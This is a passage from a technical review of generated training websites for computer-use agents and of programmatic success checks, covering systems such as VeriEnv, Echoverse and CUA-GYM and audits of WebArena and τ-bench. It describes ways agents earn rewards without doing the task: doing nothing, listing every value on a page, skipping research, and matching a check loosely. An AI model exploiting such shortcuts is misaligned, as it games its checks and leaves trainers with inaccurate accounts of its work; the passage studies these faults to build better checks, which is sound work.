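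After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of the tasks had a working solution, and the final figure was 94.8%. Defects fell from 12.4 to 3.3 per site, and defects that blocked a task fell from 4.9 to 0.7. Checking and repair took 18 minutes per site. Simple rules alone took half a minute, but they raised the share of tasks with a working solution to only 53.2%, and people completed fewer tasks after the repairs than before, so careless repairs can make a site worse. A single GPT-4 verifier reached 70.4%. When Zhang and colleagues limited their system to the same number of tokens, it still reached 87.4%, which suggests that the division of labour helps, not just the extra computing.

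The same search for solutions guided the repairs and produced the 94.8%, so that figure could be too high. Zhang and colleagues tested 720 tasks with a separately written search, which found solutions for 92.9%. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and could complete 91.7%. They did the replays themselves, but three similar results from different methods are reassuring. The paper gives no price, and its token counts are inconsistent. It reports 116,400 tokens per site, which implies 58 million for all 500 sites, but gives a total of about 18 million.

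Another weakness of these sites is that they contain no ordinary code for saving data. When the agent presses a button with a marker, a language model proposes a change to the database, and a program accepts it only if the marker and the database rules allow it. Without this check, 14.3% of updates left the site in an impossible state, compared with 2.8% with it. But an update can obey every rule and still be wrong, for instance by putting a different mouse in the cart. Unlike on the hand-built REAL sites, the same clicks may not always produce the same result.

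### Echoverse: repairing during training as well

Microsoft researchers had already used a coding agent to build six applications for *Fara-1.5* (2026), including email, a calendar and a marketplace, in a process they called semi-automated. Echoverse, which Pandya and colleagues presented in July 2026, has twelve environments. Ten are full applications, such as online banking, team chat and room booking. In the other two, agents practise using a single kind of control, date pickers in one and search filters in the other, in hundreds of designs.

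People start by writing short descriptions of scenarios, tasks and features. Agents expand these into a specification and then into claims, which are statements about the site that another agent can test. One claim might be that a guest can change the number of people in a room booking and that the saved booking contains the new number. Because the claims come from the workflows the site has to support, the builders of a bank site, for example, need to copy only the features required for its transfers, bills and disputes.

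Four kinds of agent then build, test and repair the site. Builders write the database, the server code, the pages and the tasks. Verifiers test the claims by operating the pages and reading the database behind them. Triagers read all the failures together and group those that seem to have the same cause. Fixers make the repairs, test them and undo any that break something else. In VeriEnv, the coding agent that wrote the site also looked for its bugs. Pandya and colleagues separate the two jobs so that no agent is the only one checking its own work.

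A site passes when at least 95% of its claims hold and none of the failures is serious enough to be a blocker. The agents then write tasks about records that exist in the database, and the verifiers test whether a user could complete them through the pages. The verifiers can also read the site's source code, which helps them tell an impossible task from a difficult one. At least 95% of the tasks must pass too, counting only those that survive the process. Fixers may reword a task but may not reduce its requirements to raise the pass rate.

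Pandya and colleagues used real data where they could. The booking site has about 3,700 listings from a public collection of Airbnb data, and the forum has 2.55 million comments. The agents generated the contents of the mailboxes, bank accounts and health records.

Repair continues during training. If a model fails a task, the verifiers and triagers examine the attempt to see whether the site, the task, the success check or the model was at fault. They repair the site before treating the failure as a weakness of the model. When the cause is unclear, Pandya and colleagues prefer to repair, since losing a task for a while does less harm than training on a bad one.

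This turned up faults that the earlier tests had missed. On the booking site, agents could not reliably operate the control for the number of guests, so their bookings kept the default number. A person would probably have set it without noticing a problem. Repairing the control raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. On the forum, slow pages and faulty controls had blocked 37 tasks, and after repairs a model solved 36 of them. The code-hosting site had a feature in its server code but no button for it. In team chat, the success checks no longer matched the data, and correcting them raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

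Pandya and colleagues do not report what a site costs, but it is probably well above $4, given the hand-written starting material, the many rounds of repair and the people who supervise the agents. The claims are also incomplete because agents derive them from the planned workflows. Nobody tests a feature that the plan leaves out, although an exploring agent may well come across it.

### How a broken button misleads the agent

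A dead button does limited direct harm to training. Suppose a booking site can't save any party larger than two, and the task is to book for four. If the agent makes eight attempts, all of them fail, so comparing them gives no training signal and the agent gets no practice with the control. Rejection fine-tuning has a similar result, because the training data will contain no successful booking for four.

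A broken button does more damage when the agent can succeed by avoiding it. Suppose the task is to book for two, which is also the default, and using the guest control freezes the page. Four of the eight attempts use the control to check the number of guests and fail, while the other four skip the check and succeed. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the careless attempts get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1. Training then teaches the agent to avoid the guest control, which is a bad habit on any site where the control works. Pandya and colleagues warn that agents can learn to avoid useful features because they were broken during training.

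Rewards for individual steps can make an error in a marker more harmful. Zhang and colleagues deduct 0.01 for each step and a further 0.2 when the site rejects a database update. If the marker has the wrong conditions, an agent that presses the right button loses 0.21, while one that scrolls up and down loses 0.01.

Faulty sites also make it hard to see what an agent needs to learn. On the unrepaired sites, 514 of every 1,000 tasks are impossible. An agent that can complete half of the workable tasks would fail 243 of the other 486, so impossible tasks would make up 68% of its failures. After repair, 52 tasks are impossible and the same agent would fail 474 of the other 948, so that share falls to 10%. The share rises again as the agent improves. When it can complete 90% of the workable tasks, it fails about 95 of them, and the same 52 impossible tasks make up 35% of its failures. This is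 a good reason to keep repairing a site after training has begun, as Echoverse does.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much defects harm training by putting them back into repaired sites and training the same small model on each version. Nonsensical content was the most common defect in the original sites but often did little damage. Missing submit buttons, forms that the agent could not open and success conditions that no action could satisfy were rarer but lowered the model's success rate the most. In a separate test, removing the verifier that checks whether tasks can be finished lowered the share of possible tasks from 94.8% to 75.6% and the trained model's success rate from 58.7% to 38.5%. The direction of the effect is what one would expect, but a larger agent might cope better with defective training sites, since this model had fewer than 10 million parameters, thousands of times fewer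 than a typical language model.

### What guarantees that a site works

| System | Starting point | Main evidence that a task is possible | Known faults | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv (Chae and colleagues) | Screenshots | Code finds the answer in the database | 29% of sites failed, and 10% of sampled tasks were not possible | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes |
| AutoWebWorld (Wu and colleagues) | A theme and a site's name | A script completes the task in a browser | No rate given for discarded solutions | About $4 |
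| Trustworthy worlds (Zhang and colleagues) | A description of a kind of site | A search finds a sequence of actions that works | 5% of tasks and 3.3 defects per site | 18 minutes of checking and repair, no price given |
| Echoverse (Pandya and colleagues) | Hand-written scenarios | Separate agents test the pages, code and database | Up to 5% of claims and of surviving tasks | Not given |

The best evidence that a task is possible is a solution carried out through the same pages the agent will use. AutoWebWorld has the strongest guarantee of the four because it has such a solution for every task it keeps. It can do this because its sites are simple enough for a program to list their states. A program would never finish searching every state of a forum with millions of comments, so Echoverse relies on an agent that can read the code to judge whether a task is possible. The agent is sometimes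 wrong, as the guest control shows, but it can cover shared data and long workflows that AutoWebWorld leaves out. VeriEnv has the weakest evidence because its code bypasses the pages. Replaying a solution to each task in the browser would be an obvious improvement.

Newer systems use parts of these methods. In *MintAct* (September 2026), coding agents adapt imitation phone and desktop systems and revise each one until its tasks can be solved. This produced 3,348 environments with around 16,300 tasks. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (October 2026) builds the full contents of an invented person's computer one day at a time, with web applications and files that record what the person has been doing. A second coding agent compares each result with the plan for that day and asks for corrections.

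Replaying a solution shows only that one route through a site works. A learning agent will try others, such as going back from the checkout to change the order or opening the same product in two tabs. A real shop has to handle both, but a generated one may lose the cart, and the resulting failure will look like the agent's mistake. Test scripts that follow the shortest route are unlikely to find such faults, so some will appear only during training.

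## How a programmatic success check works

Programmatic checks differ mainly in what they inspect. Some read only the agent's final answer, some examine the page where the agent stopped, and others read the database. Each kind of evidence is incomplete, so it can be used to judge success on only some tasks.

### What a check can inspect

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with stored text. In VeriEnv, the system that copies sites from screenshots, this check comes in four forms. An exact match requires the answer to equal the stored text. "Must include" requires the stored text to appear in the answer, and "must include all" requires every item on a list to appear. A fuzzy match accepts an answer that is close enough to the stored text.

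These checks suit questions with one short answer, such as a price or an opening time, but they can still misjudge an answer because of how it is written. In one sample task from Chae and colleagues, the agent must report how many results a pet adoption site shows for cats, and its answer must include "2". Taken literally, that rule also accepts "12" and "20". Requiring an exact match would instead reject "There are 2 cats". On a copy of an airline's site, the check looks for the fare "320.00", so an agent that answers "$320" would get no reward.

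In another sample task, the agent must report how serious the interaction between two drugs is and what the site advises. The check looks only for the word "minor". This is a partial check, one that covers only some of the task's requirements, so an agent could pass it with invented advice.

An answer is also poor evidence that the agent changed anything. On the copy of Best Buy, one task asks the agent to sign in, save two particular products and report how many are on its saved list. The check gives the full reward for the answer "2", even if the agent worked it out from the instruction without opening the site.

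A check can also look at the address of the final page. This is enough for tasks such as opening a certain product, or applying a filter if the site puts its filters in the address. The address is weak evidence of whether a form saved its data. If several addresses lead to the same page, the check must accept all of them, or it will fail agents that took another route.

The sites in *AutoWebWorld* follow written rules, so a check there can require a goal state, which is a page together with the values stored on it. This works for any task whose outcome the rules describe. But the confirmation page of the lamp shop in the previous section stores nothing, so if the shop also sold black lamps, a check for that page would pass even if the agent bought a black lamp instead of a white one. To prevent this, the rules would have to copy the colour to the confirmation page.

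Reading the database is the best way to check bookings, messages, payments and settings, because these tasks are meant to leave a record. It doesn't help with tasks that leave no record, such as finding a fact, where the check also needs the agent's answer. It also works badly for checking how something looks. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *OpenComputer* when they generated tasks for desktop programs. In the diagram editor Draw.io, code can list the boxes and arrows in a file but can't always determine whether an arrow connects the right two boxes. *OpenComputer* leaves 17 tasks out of its benchmark because code could not reliably check every requirement.

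### A booking task with a lax and a strict check

Suppose an agent on a holiday rental site gets the task "Book the Lake Cabin for two guests from 3 to 5 March." The agent acts for user 7. The cabin is listing 12 and costs $120 a night. The site stores bookings and payments in separate tables, and each table starts with one row from another customer. A correct episode adds one row to each table.

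The bookings table:

| Booking | User | Listing | Check-in | Check-out | Guests | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 3 | 12 | 10 March | 12 March | 2 | Before and after |
| 502 | 7 | 12 | 3 March | 5 March | 2 | After only |

The payments table:

| Payment | Booking | Amount | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801 | 501 | $240 | Before and after |
| 802 | 502 | $240 | After only |

The state diff leaves out the rows that stayed the same:

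```
added to bookings:  502, user 7, listing 12, 3 March to 5 March, 2 guests
added to payments:  802, booking 502, $240
```

A lax check passes if the final database contains the right booking, while a strict check also uses the diff between the initial and final databases to confirm that nothing else changed.

```
right(b):  b.user = 7 and b.listing = 12 and b.guests = 2
           and b.check_in = 3 March and b.check_out = 5 March

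lax check:
    return 1 if the final database has any booking b with right(b)
    otherwise return 0

strict check:
    return 1 if the diff adds exactly one booking b, with right(b),
             and exactly one payment, of $240 for b,
             and contains no other change
    otherwise return 0
```

Here is what the two checks return for four different episodes:

| Episode | State diff | Lax check | Strict check |
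|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the right booking | One booking, one payment | 1 | 1 |
| The agent books 4 to 6 March instead | One booking with the wrong dates, one payment | 0 | 0 |
| The right booking exists at the start and the agent does nothing | Empty | 1 | 0 |
| The agent makes the right booking and also books a second cabin | Two bookings, two payments | 1 | 0 |

The lax check rewards three of the four episodes, but only one of those three is a real success. It rejects the other episode, which has the wrong dates, only because the check's author included a line that tests the dates.

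A booking can exist at the start because a reset failed or because the generated data included it. An agent that finds the booking and tells the user about it has behaved sensibly, so the strict check's score of 0 isn't quite fair either. The task is at fault, and the trainer can catch this before training by running the lax check on the starting database and discarding the task if the check passes.

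The strict check would fail a correct agent that saved the cabin to its favourites first, or one whose visit changed a "last viewed" date. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 32,112 generated tasks for desktop programs and imitation web applications, leaves such dates out of the diff. Someone still has to decide which other side effects matter. For this task, a reasonable check might allow new favourites but no extra bookings or payments.

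Neither check examines how the agent reached the final state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. Suppose the agent books the wrong dates, cancels, and then books the right ones. The strict check's result depends on how the site stores cancellations. If the site erases cancelled bookings and their payments, the diff matches that of a perfect episode. If the site keeps them and marks them as cancelled, the strict check returns 0.

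### How Echoverse grades an episode

The check that Pandya and colleagues use in Echoverse falls between the lax and the strict one. When their system creates a task, it queries the site's starting database and stores the result as a reference. The rule for using the reference depends on the kind of task:

- A read task asks for information. The agent's answer has to mean the same as the reference answer.
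- A write task asks for a change. The reference change has to appear in the diff between an untouched copy of the database and the final one.
- A mixed task asks for both, and its score is the lower of the two. An agent that makes the right booking but reports the wrong total gets the minimum of 1 and 0, which is 0.

Of the 353 tasks in the reinforcement learning run, 180 were mixed, 108 were write tasks and 65 were read tasks.

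The reference comes from the database, so it can't contain an invented fact, but it can still be wrong for the task. If the user asks for the cheapest cabin available in March and the query doesn't check availability, the reference may be the price of a cabin that the user can't book.

Code produces the reference and the diff, but a language model (GPT-4.1 in the reinforcement learning run) compares them. The model receives the goal, the reference, and either the agent's answer or the diff. It doesn't receive the screenshots, the actions or the agent's account of them, so an agent can't earn the reward for a booking just by claiming to have made it. This comparison is much easier than judging success on a live site. The model mainly has to recognise that $288 is an acceptable answer when the database has $287.62, or that 157,286,400 bytes is the same as 150 MB. It can still make mistakes,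 and it may give different verdicts on the same evidence.

Some of its instructions are lenient. An answer counts as correct if it includes the right information, even if it also includes other information. That is sensible when an agent gives the time of a meeting as well as the date, but it could also reward an agent that lists every price on the page. The model may also accept a slightly different count, such as 47 instead of 48, if the way the site displays its data could explain the difference.

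Under the instructions for write tasks, "Extra changes are OK as long as the required change was made." Pandya and colleagues intend this to cover cases such as an agent that stars an email while marking it as read. In the cabin example, the agent correctly gets no reward when the booking already existed, because the diff is empty. But an agent that also booked a second cabin gets the reward, as would an agent on the banking site that made the right transfer and then sent the same amount again.

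Side effects are even easier to miss in read tasks, because the model never sees the diff for those tasks. An agent that books a cabin while looking up its price can get full marks. The training run also uses a model to judge individual steps, but the success check alone gives the agent no reason to avoid side effects.

A smaller problem is that the scoring guide doesn't cover half-finished work. The score is 1 if all the required changes are present, and 0 if none are or if they are completely wrong. Archiving three of five messages fits neither description. The model would probably give 0, since it is also instructed to look for the required changes, but the guide should include this rule.

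### Generating the task and the check together

Programmers wrote the checks for WebArena by hand, which is too slow for hundreds of generated sites. Newer systems have a language model write the task and its check together, then test whether the check matches the task.

In VeriEnv, each task comes with a validation program. For the task about the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the program looks up the listing's name and minimum monthly price. Slightly simplified, it is:

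```
results = search_listings("Columbus, OH", sort = "price_asc", limit = 1)
first = results.items[0]
return first.name, first.min_price
```

The program confirms that an answer exists and supplies the text that the check will look for in the agent's reply, so nobody has to look up the answer by hand. The method favours questions with a single answer. Chae and colleagues contrast these questions with the tasks PAE generated for live sites, where a vague request for a recipe could have many good answers and a judge might accept any page that looked relevant.

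The stored answer is right for only one version of the data. Chae and colleagues give the answer to the Columbus question as Reed-Hill Apartments in one place and The Charles at Bexley in another. They don't explain the difference, but a reset that changed the site's random data could have caused it. Rerunning the validation program after each reset would fix this.

All the listed sample checks test the agent's answer, even for tasks that change something on the site. The same Python interface could read the saved products from the database instead, which would stop an agent from passing the Best Buy task by just answering "2".

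*CUA-GYM* divides the work between several agents. Wang and colleagues found that if one agent builds the correct final state and also writes the check, the check tends to repeat the steps of the construction instead of testing whether the task is done. Their system therefore works like this:

1. An agent called the Generator writes two scripts. One creates the starting state and the other creates a correct finished state. Each runs on its own virtual machine.
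2. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the check from the task description. It can inspect the states of the two machines but can't read the Generator's scripts.
3. A third agent, the Orchestrator, runs the check on both machines. It has to return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one.
4. If anything fails, the Discriminator reports the problem and the agents try again. After five failed rounds, the system drops the task.

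Both scripts must also run without errors, and the check must not use certain shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists or marking a chart correct without inspecting it.

A check can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, as one of the published examples shows. The task is to pad employee numbers with zeros to five digits, using a spreadsheet's TEXT function. The right formula for the first employee is `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`. The check requires a formula that begins with TEXT, contains "00000" and refers to the right cell. But six zeros also contain five in a row, so an agent that typed `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` and did the same in the other rows would get full marks for a column of six-digit numbers. The test on the two machines can't reveal this fault, because the starting sheet has no formulas and the finished sheet has the correct ones.

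Tasks that pass this loop go through two more filters. First, models from different families vote on whether to keep each task, and they can suggest clearer wording. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task several times, and both the check and a vision-language judge score each attempt. If the two scores differ too much, the Discriminator has to revise the check. If neither the check nor the judge counts any attempt as a success, the system removes the task. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the second filter removed another 1,278, together about 12% of the tasks that had passed the loop.

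This is a good use of a model judge because it helps find faults in the check before training, and the corrected check can then score any number of episodes. But the filter also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for Claude. Pandya and colleagues chose not to select tasks by a model's success because the collection would then reflect that model's strengths.

Wei and colleagues start with the tools that read an application's state. For each of the 33 desktop programs in *OpenComputer*, a coding agent writes a set of inspection endpoints, small commands that each report one part of the state, such as a browser's bookmarks or the contents of a spreadsheet. Each program has about 18 endpoints on average, and a typical task uses about seven checks.

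Many tasks can rely on the same endpoint, so each endpoint is worth testing thoroughly. The coding agent tries each one with correct and incorrect data, missing files and programs that aren't running. A strong computer-use agent then attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks in each program. A model judge decides which requirements the agent met, and the system compares these verdicts with the results of the checks. If they disagree because of a fault in the check, the system repairs the check and runs it again on the same saved final state. It isn't allowed to change the task or the expected result to resolve the disagreement. A wrong verdict from the judge could still lead to a bad repair.

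Wei and colleagues also have the model propose tasks before it sees the list of endpoints, because it might otherwise suggest only tasks that are easy to check. If no existing endpoint reads a proposed task's outcome but code could, the coding agent writes a new endpoint.

The reward in *OpenComputer* is the share of a task's checks that pass. An agent that passes six of seven gets 0.86. Partial credit helps reinforcement learning when no attempt fully succeeds, because the trainer can still tell better attempts from worse ones. But the failed check may be the one that matters most, such as the date of a booking. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, its average reward was 88.4%, but it fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. For rejection fine-tuning, a trainer would normally keep only the episodes that pass every check.

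### Solver programs

The finished state in *CUA-GYM* shows that the check can recognise a correct result, but not that an agent can produce one, because the Generator's script may write the result straight into a file or database. A solver program is better evidence that an agent can complete the task, since it uses the same tools as the agent.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, used solvers to test 458,752 tasks. Their agents call Python functions instead of clicking through web pages, but the method is useful for websites too. A language model writes the instruction, then the check, the starting data and finally the solver. The solver may call only the functions that the agent can use, and it can't edit the database directly. It does have one advantage, which is that its author can see the whole database and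 doesn't have to search for the right records. The system keeps the task only if both of these are true:

check(starting database) = 0

check(database after the solver has run) = 1

For the cabin task, a database that already contains the booking would fail the first condition. A site that can't save bookings, or a check that looks for a status no function can set, would fail the second. On a website, the solver would have to use the pages themselves, as the replayed solutions in *AutoWebWorld* do.

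Szot and colleagues also add distractors, which are realistic records that the agent doesn't need. Both conditions must still hold after they are added. Distractors make the task harder and the details of the check more important. If the task is to buy a red mug and the shop sells only that mug, a check that omits the colour does no harm. Once the shop also sells a blue mug, the same check will reward buying the wrong one.

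Their databases log every change, and the check can read this log. This would solve the problem of the cancelled booking, since the log still contains a booking that the agent made and then removed. But it works only if the check uses the log, and the instructions for writing checks cover only whether the agent completed the task. The tests that Szot and colleagues use after training are stricter because they also require the agent to avoid unintended changes.

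The two conditions can't distinguish a lax check from a strict one. Both versions of the cabin check return 0 at the start and 1 after a correct booking. To tell them apart, a trainer must also test them on near misses, such as a database with a second cabin booked, where the right result is 0. The five-digit formula needs the same kind of test. A language model could write a few near misses for each task with little effort, but neither *CUA-GYM* nor Szot and colleagues require this to keep a task.

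A solver also can't reveal a misinterpretation that it shares with the check. Szot and colleagues use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write both. Suppose the instruction says "next Friday" and the model interprets this as the Friday of the current week. The solver books that date, the check accepts it, and the task passes. An agent that correctly books the Friday of the following week will get no reward. Wang and colleagues make this less likely by using separate agents to write the solver and the check, but both agents can still misread the instruction in the same way.

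## How often programmatic checks are wrong

For one WebArena task, the stored answer was 24 orders when the correct count was 21, so an agent that counted correctly would fail every time. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, corrected this task and 70 other faulty ones while testing an agent made by their employer, H Company. The original check was deterministic, meaning that it always returned the same verdict for the same answer and final state, but that verdict could be wrong about whether the agent had done the task.

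Because programmatic checks are deterministic, anyone who finds a fault like this can reproduce it, fix the stored answer and rescore every saved episode. But rerunning the check will never reveal the fault, because it returns the same wrong verdict every time. When a model judge changes its verdict on a second reading, the change at least shows that the episode is doubtful. To find an error in a programmatic check, somebody has to compare the verdict with what the agent did.

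### Correct work that the checks reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 150 episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read the actions and screenshots of every episode. Two groups of people then separately labelled 104 of the episodes, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed in some way. A majority vote settled differences between the groups. The other 46 episodes were labelled with the two models' shared verdict.

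Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were found to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible. Another 5 episodes were unclear.

| Benchmark | What the check examines | Failures audited | Task done but rejected | Task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena, a version with visual tasks | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
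| WorkArena | ServiceNow records | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| OSWorld, a desktop benchmark | Files and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| AssistantBench, questions about live sites | Answers | 23 | 0 | 5 |

On WebArena, 5 of the 23 runs marked as failures (21.7%) had succeeded. In one of them, the agent correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book, but the check rejected the list. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks with any confidence. Five errors in 23 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, and no errors in 24 with a rate as high as 14%.

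A plausible reason for WorkArena's good result is that its tasks often state exactly which values to enter, and the check compares those values with the fields of a record. OSWorld's checks also read stored data, but they rejected eight correct episodes because the agent found a valid solution that the checks did not allow for. Reading stored data therefore prevents false failures only if the check accepts every result that the instruction permits.

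The audit is also uncertain. On the 104 episodes that everyone labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight false failures instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten, so an audit based only on text logs would probably miss many errors.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole benchmark of 165 WebArena tasks instead of a sample. GPT-5.5 attempted every task under four conditions, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do similar tasks. Reviewers checked every failure and changed the verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They preferred the site's own records, then screenshots, and never relied on the agent's account alone.

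| Condition | Successes according to the checks | Successes after review | Share of real successes rejected | Share of failure verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 58 | 16% | 8% |
| 15 steps, guidance | 49 | 61 | 20% | 10% |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 57 | 25% | 11% |
| 25 steps, guidance | 51 | 63 | 19% | 11% |

The review raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Most of the runs it changed from failure to success had an answer in the wrong format, a change to the site that the check missed, or a correct result followed by an unsuitable final action. About 10% of the failure verdicts were wrong. That is less than half the rate Dong and colleagues found on WebArena, but their sample was small, and 10% is just within the uncertainty range of their estimate.

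These errors affected some conditions more than others. Without guidance, the agent appeared to have six fewer successes with the higher step limit, but after the review the difference was only one. A trainer who used the original scores to choose the step limit would have overestimated the difference.

The last two columns of the table measure different things, and how they relate depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a check rejects 20% of real successes and never accepts a failure. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the check wrongly rejects 20 episodes in 1,000 and correctly rejects 900, so about 2% of its failure verdicts are wrong. That share rises to 10% at a success rate of 35%, close to what Gan and colleagues found, and to 44% at a success rate of 80%. A stronger agent has fewer real failures, so wrong rejections make up more of the failure verdicts.

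In *WebChoreArena*, a harder benchmark built on WebArena's sites, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the original WebArena tasks, instead of in individual verdicts, to estimate the highest possible score. Of the 684 tasks that remained after leaving out the map tasks, they examined the 229 that three different agents had all failed. About 134 of these were faulty. In 75, the instruction or the stored answer was wrong or ambiguous, and in 59 the scoring method was wrong. These faulty tasks make up about 20% of the 684, so they estimated that scores would level off at around 80%. The real share of faulty tasks could be higher, because they didn't examine tasks that at least one agent had passed.

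One of the ambiguous tasks is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored answer is that this is impossible, because the site doesn't sort by rating and the category has too many products. The check failed an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating, although that looks like a reasonable response.

Some rejected answers are the agent's fault. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count an answer in the wrong format as a real failure if the instruction specified the format. But some WebArena checks required an exact match even though the instruction didn't tell the agent to give only the answer. Miyai and colleagues added that instruction to their own tasks wherever the check needed it.

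### Failures that the checks accept

None of these audits measured how often a check accepts a failure, because the reviewers examined only episodes marked as failed or tasks that several agents had failed. The corrected scores on WebArena-Lite may be too high, because the reviewers added missing successes but did not remove false ones. Accepting a failure is a more serious error for training than rejecting a success, because episodes that pass go straight into the training data.

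Zhu and colleagues tested directly for false successes in a review of ten well-known agent benchmarks. They estimated that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because many of its checks only require the right text to appear somewhere in the answer. An agent can pass these checks by listing everything on the page. WebArena also uses a language model to compare some answers with the stored ones. This model accepted empty replies for tasks that are meant to be impossible, so an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of WebArena's tasks.

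The model also accepted wrong answers. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. The agent reported 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model marked it correct. So part of WebArena's error rate comes from a model judge rather than from code.

These figures allow a rough estimate of reward precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. If the overstatement is in percentage points and the agent really succeeds 35% of the time, the checks accept between 2% and 8% of its failures. Suppose they also accept 80% of real successes, as the review of WebArena-Lite suggests. At those rates, reward precision for a weaker agent that succeeds 10% of the time would be between 53% and 80%. The estimate combines different agents and studies, but it suggests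 that even carefully written checks can reward many failures when the agent is weak.

Impossible tasks cause a larger problem in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests by calling functions. A customer might ask to change a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The agent passes if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The check reads the database correctly, but an unchanged database is poor evidence that the agent understood the rules.

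Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, found a similar fault in VisualWebArena while comparing ways of showing web pages to agents. A task on its forum site asks the agent to change its subscriptions. The check confirms only that three forums are absent from the sidebar, not that the agent added the required subscription, so an agent that does nothing earns full marks. They also excluded a task that spans two sites because the model could answer it from memory. Agents passed it nine times with the right answer but without opening the Wikipedia page they were supposed to use, so rewarding those episodes would train the agent to skip the research.

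Checks that read a log can also be wrong. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, treated the command SLEEP in the database log as evidence of one kind of attack. But an agent could put the word anywhere in its request, and the log would show it even if the database never ran the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated scores by about 33 percentage points. A check needs evidence of the attack's effect, in this case that the database paused.

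### State left over from earlier episodes

In the cabin example, the lax check rewarded an agent that did nothing, because the booking already existed. The same thing can happen when a site isn't reset between runs, because one agent's changes remain for the next.

Wei and colleagues found six successes of this kind among 7,686 scored episodes. Removing these six reversed one of the study's comparisons. They found none in 37 audited WebArena episodes, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem that affects a few percent of successes. Andreux and colleagues also warn that changes from earlier runs can affect later WebArena tasks.

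Six cases is not many, but these researchers were testing agents, and training repeats each task far more often. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times in a row on one copy of a site, with no resets and a 10% chance of success each time. Once an attempt succeeds, every later attempt passes too. The chance that attempt k earns a reward is

1 − 0.9^k

Over eight attempts, this adds up to an average of 2.9 rewards but only 0.8 real successes, so reward precision is 28% even though the check reads the database perfectly. Later attempts also do better than earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

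Leftover data can cause false failures as well. A strict check that expects one item in the cart will fail an agent that adds the right item if the cart already contained another. An earlier agent may also have deleted the message that the next agent must answer.

A state diff helps only if it compares against the right copy of the database. Echoverse uses an untouched copy, so if a reset fails and an old booking remains, the diff will show that booking as the current agent's work. It is safer to save a copy at the start of each episode and confirm that it matches the original. If the two differ, the trainer should discard the episode, since neither a pass nor a fail would be reliable.

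### Checks written by language models

People wrote most of the checks in these audits. VeriEnv provides one of the few measurements for generated checks. Chae and colleagues recruited four students to test its sites, and the students also judged whether each check would accept correct work and reject incorrect work. Two students reviewed each of the 30 samples, and they considered 76% of the checks correct.

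With 30 samples, the true figure could be from about 59% to 88%. The students agreed with each other fairly well. Their form combined both kinds of error in a single yes-or-no question, so the result does not show how many of the faulty checks would accept failures. It also doesn't mean that 24% of training episodes received the wrong reward, because it counts checks rather than verdicts. For example, a check that never accepts anything is faulty, but it gives the right verdict whenever the agent fails.

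The most common cause of errors was the reset script, which changed the site's random data without updating the stored answers. These errors are mostly false failures, because the check rejects an agent that correctly reports what is on the page.

Chae and colleagues defend the checks in two ways. First, they say that rerunning the validation program reliably finds and fixes the errors caused by resets. This seems right, and rerunning the program takes little effort. But they don't report how many checks were correct after the fix. If resets caused half the errors, 12% of the checks would still be wrong. Rerunning the program also can't help when the stored answer is right but incomplete. For example, the check for the task about two drugs would still accept an answer with invented advice if it contained the word "minor".

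Their second argument is that the checks remain informative because they follow fixed rules and anyone can inspect them. They call the result "a conservative but reliable foundation for evaluation". Inspection does help, because a person can read a short check and see that it ignores the advice. But a check with fixed rules is still unreliable if those rules are wrong. "Conservative" would mean that the checks mostly err by rejecting good work. That may be true of the errors caused by resets, but the study doesn't count false successes separately, so its results can't confirm this for the checks as a whole.

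A better test would be to have people review a few hundred episodes that the checks rewarded and decide which ones really succeeded. The share that did would directly measure reward precision. Reviewing a second sample, from the rejected episodes, would show how many successes the checks miss.

### Repairing the checks

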